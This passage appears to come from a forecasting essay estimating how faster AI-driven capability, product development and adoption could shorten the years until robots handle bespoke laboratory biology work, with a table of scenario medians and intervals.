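AI could even slow the adoption of robots. If AI coaching through a headset doubled the work each technician did per hour, a general-purpose robot would have to do the same work for $25 instead of $50 to compete. Coaching needs only phones and software, so it could reach laboratories years before the robots did. Biology would go faster, but robots would take longer to reach a quarter of the bespoke work.

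The illustration shows how much difference the later stages could make.

| Change | Median total (years) | 80% interval (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Capability twice as fast from now | 11.7 | 7.0 to 19.4 |
| All three stages twice as fast from now | 7.5 | 4.3 to 13.0 |
| All three twice as fast, starting in four years | 9.5 | 6.3 to 15.0 |
| Capability ten times as fast, the others twice as fast | 4.8 | 2.8 to 8.0 |

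Doubling the speed of every stage cuts the median to 7.5 years, which is sooner than if a robot passed the capability test tomorrow and nothing else changed. The third row applies the late-start formula to the whole wait, so the first four years pass normally and the remaining 11 take 5.5, for a total of 9.5 years. Four years from now is close to Greenblatt's median date for the weaker form of automated AI research. A general speed-up starting then would save more time than doubling the speed of the capability stage alone starting today.

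In the last row, most of the extra reduction in time comes from faster adoption. With capability progressing ten times as fast, doubling the speed of the product stage lowers the median from 8.8 years to 7.3, and doubling the speed of adoption as well lowers it to 4.8. The evidence for faster adoption is much weaker than the evidence for faster research, because adoption depends on who pays for the robots and whether biologists trust them.
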